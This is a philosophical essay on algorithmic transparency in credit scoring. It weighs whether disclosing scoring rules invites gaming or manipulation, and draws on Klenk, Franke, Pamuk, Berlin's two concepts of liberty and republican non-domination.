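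Talbert's worry is nearly the opposite of Wang's fear that borrowers who know the rules will become the customers lenders want. Talbert fears they will only look like those customers. Both may happen, to different borrowers. Where the risk is high, Talbert would give the details to regulators, independent auditors and approved researchers, and require companies to tell regulators about any statistically significant differences in how a system performs across groups. Borrowers would still learn that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and they could challenge the result.

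This would spare most people much reflection, as Whitehead would have liked. But Talbert admits that people find it harder to contest a decision when they lack the details. They would also find it harder to apply Franke's test, because an auditor who can check a score's accuracy still can't tell a borrower whether she would want the loan if she knew why she wanted it.

There is also reason to be suspicious when companies cite gaming to justify secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that such claims can hide the self-interest of whoever runs the algorithm. They reserve the word "gaming" for behaviour that wins people results they don't deserve. They see nothing wrong with a borrower who starts paying on time because she has learned that it counts, since she is improving her eligibility. They would have companies disclose different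 things to borrowers, competitors and the general public. Companies could start with error rates, because publishing them reveals neither trade secrets nor ways to cheat. If a lender's errors mostly affected one group, or were mostly in one direction, the lender would have to explain why or disclose more.

Explanations that do reach the people concerned can also cause problems. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), a study of the algorithms governments use, Zeynep Pamuk considers explanations that tell a person what to change to get a different decision. Such advice gives people more power to reach their goals, but it also gives whoever chooses the advice more power over them. Pamuk imagines parents learning from a child-protection algorithm that they must move house or get mental health treatment to keep their child. The parents could hardly refuse, and they could not judge whether the advice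 made sense. Complying would also make the algorithm's predictions more accurate and the system harder to reform.

FICO's advice to borrowers is milder and easier to understand, and borrowers don't risk losing a child. But it has the same form, in that it tells people how to do better under the present standard and leaves the standard unchanged.

Pamuk says publishing the full technical details doesn't solve this, because ordinary people then depend on experts to interpret them. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were unusually open about their child-welfare algorithm, and the main result was a dispute among researchers over whether it was biased. Pamuk would instead require officials to justify the whole system in public, including what they built it to achieve, which errors they were willing to accept, and who gained and lost by it.

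Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in England when the pandemic forced the cancellation of these school-leaving exams. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. An explanation addressed to one of those students might have advised her to work harder. But people protested because the government explained its own choices, including its wish to limit grade inflation, and they could see how those choices had produced the pattern. The head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned, although according to Pamuk the algorithm was legal.

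A similar justification for credit scoring would have to explain why the score rewards what it does, how lenders profit from it, and whom they wrongly turn away because of it. That would supply the knowledge Franke's borrower lacks when she uses her card and give Wang's citizens something to argue about. It would not help a borrower who has already adopted the lenders' view of everything, but she might at least hear from people who haven't.

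But customers can't vote out a lender the way citizens can vote out a government. Cofone and Strandburg argue that private decision-makers are also, to varying degrees, agents of the public, which would give legislators grounds to demand such a justification from them. Pamuk warns that even then, the justification would achieve little without a critical audience and an effective way to punish those responsible.

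## Whether guarding against manipulation serves liberty or endangers it

A legislator who wanted to hold lenders to better explanations would first need to know what makes an explanation manipulative. Klenk proposed an answer in 2023 that doesn't depend on borrowers' weaknesses. Franke replied the next year that protecting people from this kind of manipulation carries a political risk that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had described in the 1950s.

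### Klenk's indifference view

According to Klenk, an influence is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

- It aims at some effect, so accidents don't count.
- The aim of revealing reasons to the target doesn't explain why the influencer chose this means of achieving the effect.

Suppose a politician puts a photo of foreign-looking people in a campaign ad. If he chose it because it will inflame racial hatred, and not because it shows voters any reason to support him, he is manipulating them. A politician who uses good arguments may be manipulating voters too. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who argues rationally with voters only because she expects this to win her the election. Klenk suspects that she is manipulating them, since she cares only about what works.

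Whether disclosure is manipulative depends on why a company chose a particular way of explaining its algorithm, which may differ from why it decided to explain it at all. For example, a company may become transparent out of moral conviction and then have to choose between written text and short videos. It is manipulating people if it picks videos to look good to users and to academics who study transparency, but not if it picks them because they help people understand.

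In the reply to Franke, Klenk describes an organisation that explains its credit-rating algorithm to satisfy the law and win users' trust. Unless it designed the explanation to show users why the system deserves their trust, the explanation is manipulative, even if every word is true. Only the influencer's motives count, not what happens to the people on the receiving end. For a lender, this gives four possible cases:

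| | The explanation helps borrowers | The explanation doesn't help them |
|---|---|---|
| The lender chose it to reveal reasons | Not manipulative | Not manipulative, just unsuccessful |
| The lender chose it only to win trust | Manipulative | Manipulative |

Klenk's account suits credit scoring in some ways. It doesn't require lenders to want to harm anyone, and most of them probably just want to make money. It also makes norm objectification a possible result of manipulation, so the charge of manipulation no longer depends on proving that norm objectification happens.

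Klenk's view is hard to accept in the case of the helpful but self-interested lender, though. Klenk would have to call a clear and accurate guide manipulation if the marketing department chose its format to build trust, even if the guide helped thousands of borrowers. Klenk compares this with deception, since a deceiver can accidentally lead people to believe the truth. But we would normally say that such a person tried to deceive them and failed. By the same reasoning, the lender tried to manipulate its borrowers but informed them instead.

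People also have several motives at once. Klenk tentatively suggests that the wish to reveal reasons needn't be the main one, as long as it is robust enough that the influencer would make the same choice in a range of other circumstances. An outsider could look for evidence of this by comparing the explanation a company gave with others it could have given. For example, a writer claiming that credit scores are not unfair to minorities is probably more likely to include the average scores by race if the aim is to let readers judge the claim for themselves than if it is only to reassure them.

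Companies raise a further difficulty because they may not have motives in the way people do. Klenk therefore looks at what a design is for. If a website makes it easy to start a subscription and hard to cancel one, Klenk would say the design's function is to lock customers in, whatever any individual designer intended. This partly answers Graff's objection that the people behind social media feeds may not intend any manipulation. But nearly everything a company publishes has some commercial function, so the definition may now be too broad. Klenk acknowledges a version of this problem for generative AI.

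One of Klenk's examples seems to go too far in this direction. Developers might explain an algorithm in a certain way simply because their software library includes a feature for it. They would be indifferent to revealing reasons, but the definition also requires that they aim at some effect, and it isn't clear that they would.

### Berlin's two concepts of liberty

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) distinguishes negative liberty from positive liberty. Negative liberty concerns how much a person can do without interference from others. Positive liberty concerns who or what controls the person's choices, and it comes from the wish to be one's own master.

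The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a driver addicted to cigarettes who turns towards a tobacco shop, knowing she will probably miss her train to an important appointment. She has negative liberty because nobody is blocking her way. But she lacks positive liberty because she can't control a craving she would rather be rid of. The entry also compares negative liberty to the number of doors open to a person, and positive liberty to going through the right doors for the right reasons.

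Berlin thought the ideal of self-mastery was easy to abuse. It suggests that each person has a rational, higher self that ought to rule and a lower self made up of impulses. A ruler can then claim to know what people's higher selves want, perhaps by identifying those selves with a nation or a class. In what Berlin calls a "monstrous impersonation", he can tell people who resist that they have really chosen what he is forcing on them, and that he is setting them free.

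It is worse than ordinary paternalism, which overrides people's wishes for their own good without having to pretend that they chose it. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* illustrates paternalism with officials who put fluoride in drinking water to protect people's teeth, whether or not people want it.

Berlin was making a historical claim, not a logical one. He thought people could twist negative liberty too, for example by demanding unlimited freedom for factory owners, who could then send children down coal mines. But he believed the abuse of positive liberty had done more damage in the modern world. In a later passage that the Open University reprints, he called positive liberty "a valid universal goal" and wondered why anyone had supposed he doubted it.

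### Franke's argument

Franke's short commentary, *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024), uses Berlin's distinction to work out what the critics of transparency are worried about. In Klenk's quotations and reconstruction, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Transparency requires information of sufficient quantity and quality. This seems to be enough to make people free in the negative sense when they act on it.
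2. Critics who still see a danger of manipulation must therefore be worried about positive liberty.
3. For Wang, the connection is direct, because Wang fears that disclosure leads people away from their true interests. For Klenk, it is indirect. A company that wants to avoid manipulating people must aim to improve their decisions by revealing reasons, which "certainly amounts to increasing the positive liberty of users".
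4. If Berlin is right, those who promote positive liberty are more likely to go wrong than those who promote negative liberty. Someone has to interpret the ideal, and Franke suspects that this may not fit easily with due process and the rule of law.

Franke thinks Wang's view perhaps calls for even more caution than Klenk's. Wang writes that transparency doesn't prove that FICO "really cares about credit users' true interests". Officials would be doing what Berlin feared if they decided what those true interests were, overruled borrowers who disagreed and told them they were freer as a result.

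But it matters whom the officials coerce. Berlin's tyrant forces people to obey in the name of their own higher selves. A law that makes lenders explain their scores more fully coerces lenders for the sake of borrowers, and nobody tells the lenders that it makes them freer. Borrowers can ignore the explanation. A ban on publishing the factors behind a score, meant to stop borrowers from training themselves to please lenders, would be different. It would deny borrowers useful information they want, supposedly to make them more independent. Franke's warning is a good argument against such a ban, but neither Wang nor Klenk recommends one.

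The claim about negative liberty can also be disputed. *Psychological interference, liberty and technology* (2022) argues that psychological influence, such as personalised nudging based on large amounts of data, can count as interference. If so, a manipulator could reduce a person's negative liberty even when that person has plenty of accurate information, and people could worry about manipulation without committing themselves to positive liberty. But a list of five factors that anyone can read on a public website is very different from a personalised nudge.

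### Whether revealing reasons serves negative liberty

Klenk first replies that the indifference view fits negative liberty better than positive liberty. Suppose a lender tells a customer that an algorithm's output determines her credit rating. This is accurate, but if she doesn't know what a credit rating is, it gives her no reason to do anything. Klenk concludes that revealing reasons is part of giving people good information, which Franke had already connected with negative liberty. In the encyclopedia's metaphor, people need to know where the doors are before the doors can be open to them in the relevant sense.

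This is a fair reply to Franke, who granted that information matters to negative liberty, but Berlin might not have agreed that it does. For Berlin, people lack political liberty only if others prevent them from doing something. He says it would be eccentric to call himself enslaved because he can't understand the darker pages of Hegel. A borrower who can't understand an explanation of her credit score seems to be in the same position, unless the lender made the explanation obscure on purpose.

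Berlin's description of positive liberty includes the wish "to be moved by reasons, by conscious purposes, which are my own". That is very close to what Klenk wants companies to offer their users, so I think Franke is right that the two are aligned.

But the alignment needn't count against Klenk. Berlin writes, in setting out Kant's ideal of autonomy, that reformers who manipulate people towards goals only the reformers can see treat those people as objects without wills of their own. So although rulers have abused the ideal of self-mastery, it also gives people one of their best reasons to object when rulers manipulate them.

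### Whether Klenk's view leads to coercion

Klenk denies that the indifference view risks authoritarianism, even if it is aligned with positive liberty, because it prescribes how people should influence one another, by trying to reveal reasons, but not what anyone should believe or want. A lender that explains in good faith how it scored a borrower meets this standard, whether or not the borrower then takes out a loan.

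Klenk compares this with the philosopher John Christman's account of positive liberty, which is also neutral about what people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Christman's account with a Muslim woman who accepts the fundamentalist doctrines of her family. She is unfree if someone indoctrinated her, but free if she weighed those doctrines rationally and had other reasonable options that she knew about. Forcing her to live differently could not make her freer, so Berlin's ruler could not justify coercing her in the name of freedom.

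This is Klenk's best reply, but it depends on what counts as a reason. If a borrower wants a mortgage, an official can identify the facts that would help her get one without judging whether she ought to want it. But suppose a lender's explanation leaves out the view that living on credit is a poor way to live. Whether the lender has failed to reveal a reason depends on whether borrowers can have such a reason regardless of what they want, and Klenk leaves the exact nature of the ideal for further work. If officials drew up a list of reasons that everyone has, they would come close to describing a higher self.

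The encyclopedia entry mentions a milder conflict that would remain in any case. A state that wanted people to form their desires more freely might use taxes to pay for public enlightenment, and some taxpayers would rather have spent the money on something else. This does reduce their negative liberty, though it is far from tyranny.

Franke's point about due process seems stronger when applied to the lenders. A law against manipulative transparency, in Klenk's sense, would require courts to find out why a company chose a video over a page of text. Courts examine motives in fraud cases, but they also look for a false or misleading statement. Under this law, two lenders could publish the same accurate explanation and only one would be guilty. A regulator would do better to set standards for the explanations, for example by testing whether ordinary borrowers understand them. But such a rule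 would no longer target manipulation as Klenk defines it.

Klenk can accept this because, according to a further reply to Franke, calling an explanation manipulative doesn't settle whether anyone should restrict it. A lender may act for the wrong reasons and still inform borrowers well. Anyone who wants to regulate manipulative transparency therefore needs a separate ethical argument. This reply succeeds, but it makes the charge of manipulation less useful to a legislator.

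*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) describes two arguments that might fill the gap. Kantians object that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. Welfarists, who judge acts by how well people's lives go, object that manipulators replace people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who probably know less about those lives. The welfarist argument doesn't involve a higher self, and it applies as much to meddling officials as to meddling lenders. But it gives no reason to object to the self-interested lender whose guide helps borrowers choose well for themselves.

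### Whether the worry extends to AI ethics as a whole

Klenk finally suggests that Franke's worry, if sound, applies to the ethics of technology in general. People in that field try to build values such as autonomy, justice and beneficence into systems from the start. They disagree about what these values mean, just as people disagree about what a higher self would want. Anyone with enough influence can interpret the values to suit themselves.

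This stretches Berlin's warning too far. Berlin was warning against describing coercion as the freedom of the people coerced, though vague values can excuse many other abuses. Someone who restricts an algorithm for the sake of justice or public health doesn't make that claim, and neither do the officials with the fluoride. The warning does apply to autonomy, which is close to positive liberty. A designer should take it seriously when steering users towards what they would supposedly want on reflection, against what they say they want.

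Franke doesn't appear to have answered Klenk in print. In *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) consider systems that adapt their explanations to the user as they interact. They warn that the user's involvement and the system's humanlike manner can make it seem more trustworthy, regardless of whether its explanations are adequate. Klenk's question about the choice of means would therefore be more urgent if a lender replaced its web page with a friendly chatbot.

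### Freedom as non-domination

Wang's deepest concern, unequal power, fits neither of Berlin's concepts very well. A lender can have great power over borrowers without interfering with them, even if the borrowers are perfectly rational and self-controlled. Philosophers in the republican tradition offer a third concept, on which people are free only if no one has uncontrolled power over them. They call such power domination. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave may have plenty of negative liberty, but the master could take it away at any time.

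Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies this idea to AI systems in areas such as healthcare and public administration. The people who develop and deploy these systems make decisions that affect everyone else. Because the systems are opaque, these people are hard to hold to account, and wider social structures make them hard to challenge. Maas argues that this uncontrolled power is a loss of freedom even before anyone uses it, and that making a system more explainable doesn't remove that power. This is close to the advice in *Transparency as Manipulation?* not to open the black box without challenging the power relations around it.

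*Digital Domination* (2025) similarly argues that algorithms shape people's behaviour for their creators' benefit, while users have little power in return. Someone who looks only for interference will miss this kind of unfreedom.

Credit scoring seems to fit the pattern. A borrower can go to another lender, but since most large American lenders use FICO scores, she will probably meet the same standard there. Wang could call her dominated without deciding what her true interests are or showing that she has stopped questioning the standard. The claim would hold even if she were content with the standard, as Wang's comparison to slavery was meant to show.

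Non-domination also avoids most of the danger that worries Franke. Republicans include limits on arbitrary power in their definition of freedom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An official who imposed his own ideal of the good borrower at his discretion would be dominating people, so he couldn't claim to be freeing them in the republican sense.

But this makes Wang's argument a stronger objection to lenders' power than to transparency. FICO would have as much power if it explained nothing, and probably more, because borrowers can't contest a standard they don't know. It is also unclear how much control borrowers would need to count as free. American borrowers, for instance, can already dispute errors in their credit reports, which gives them some control over the data but no say in what raises their score. No law can make arbitrary interference impossible, and critics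 say that republicans who settle for making it unlikely end up protecting negative liberty.
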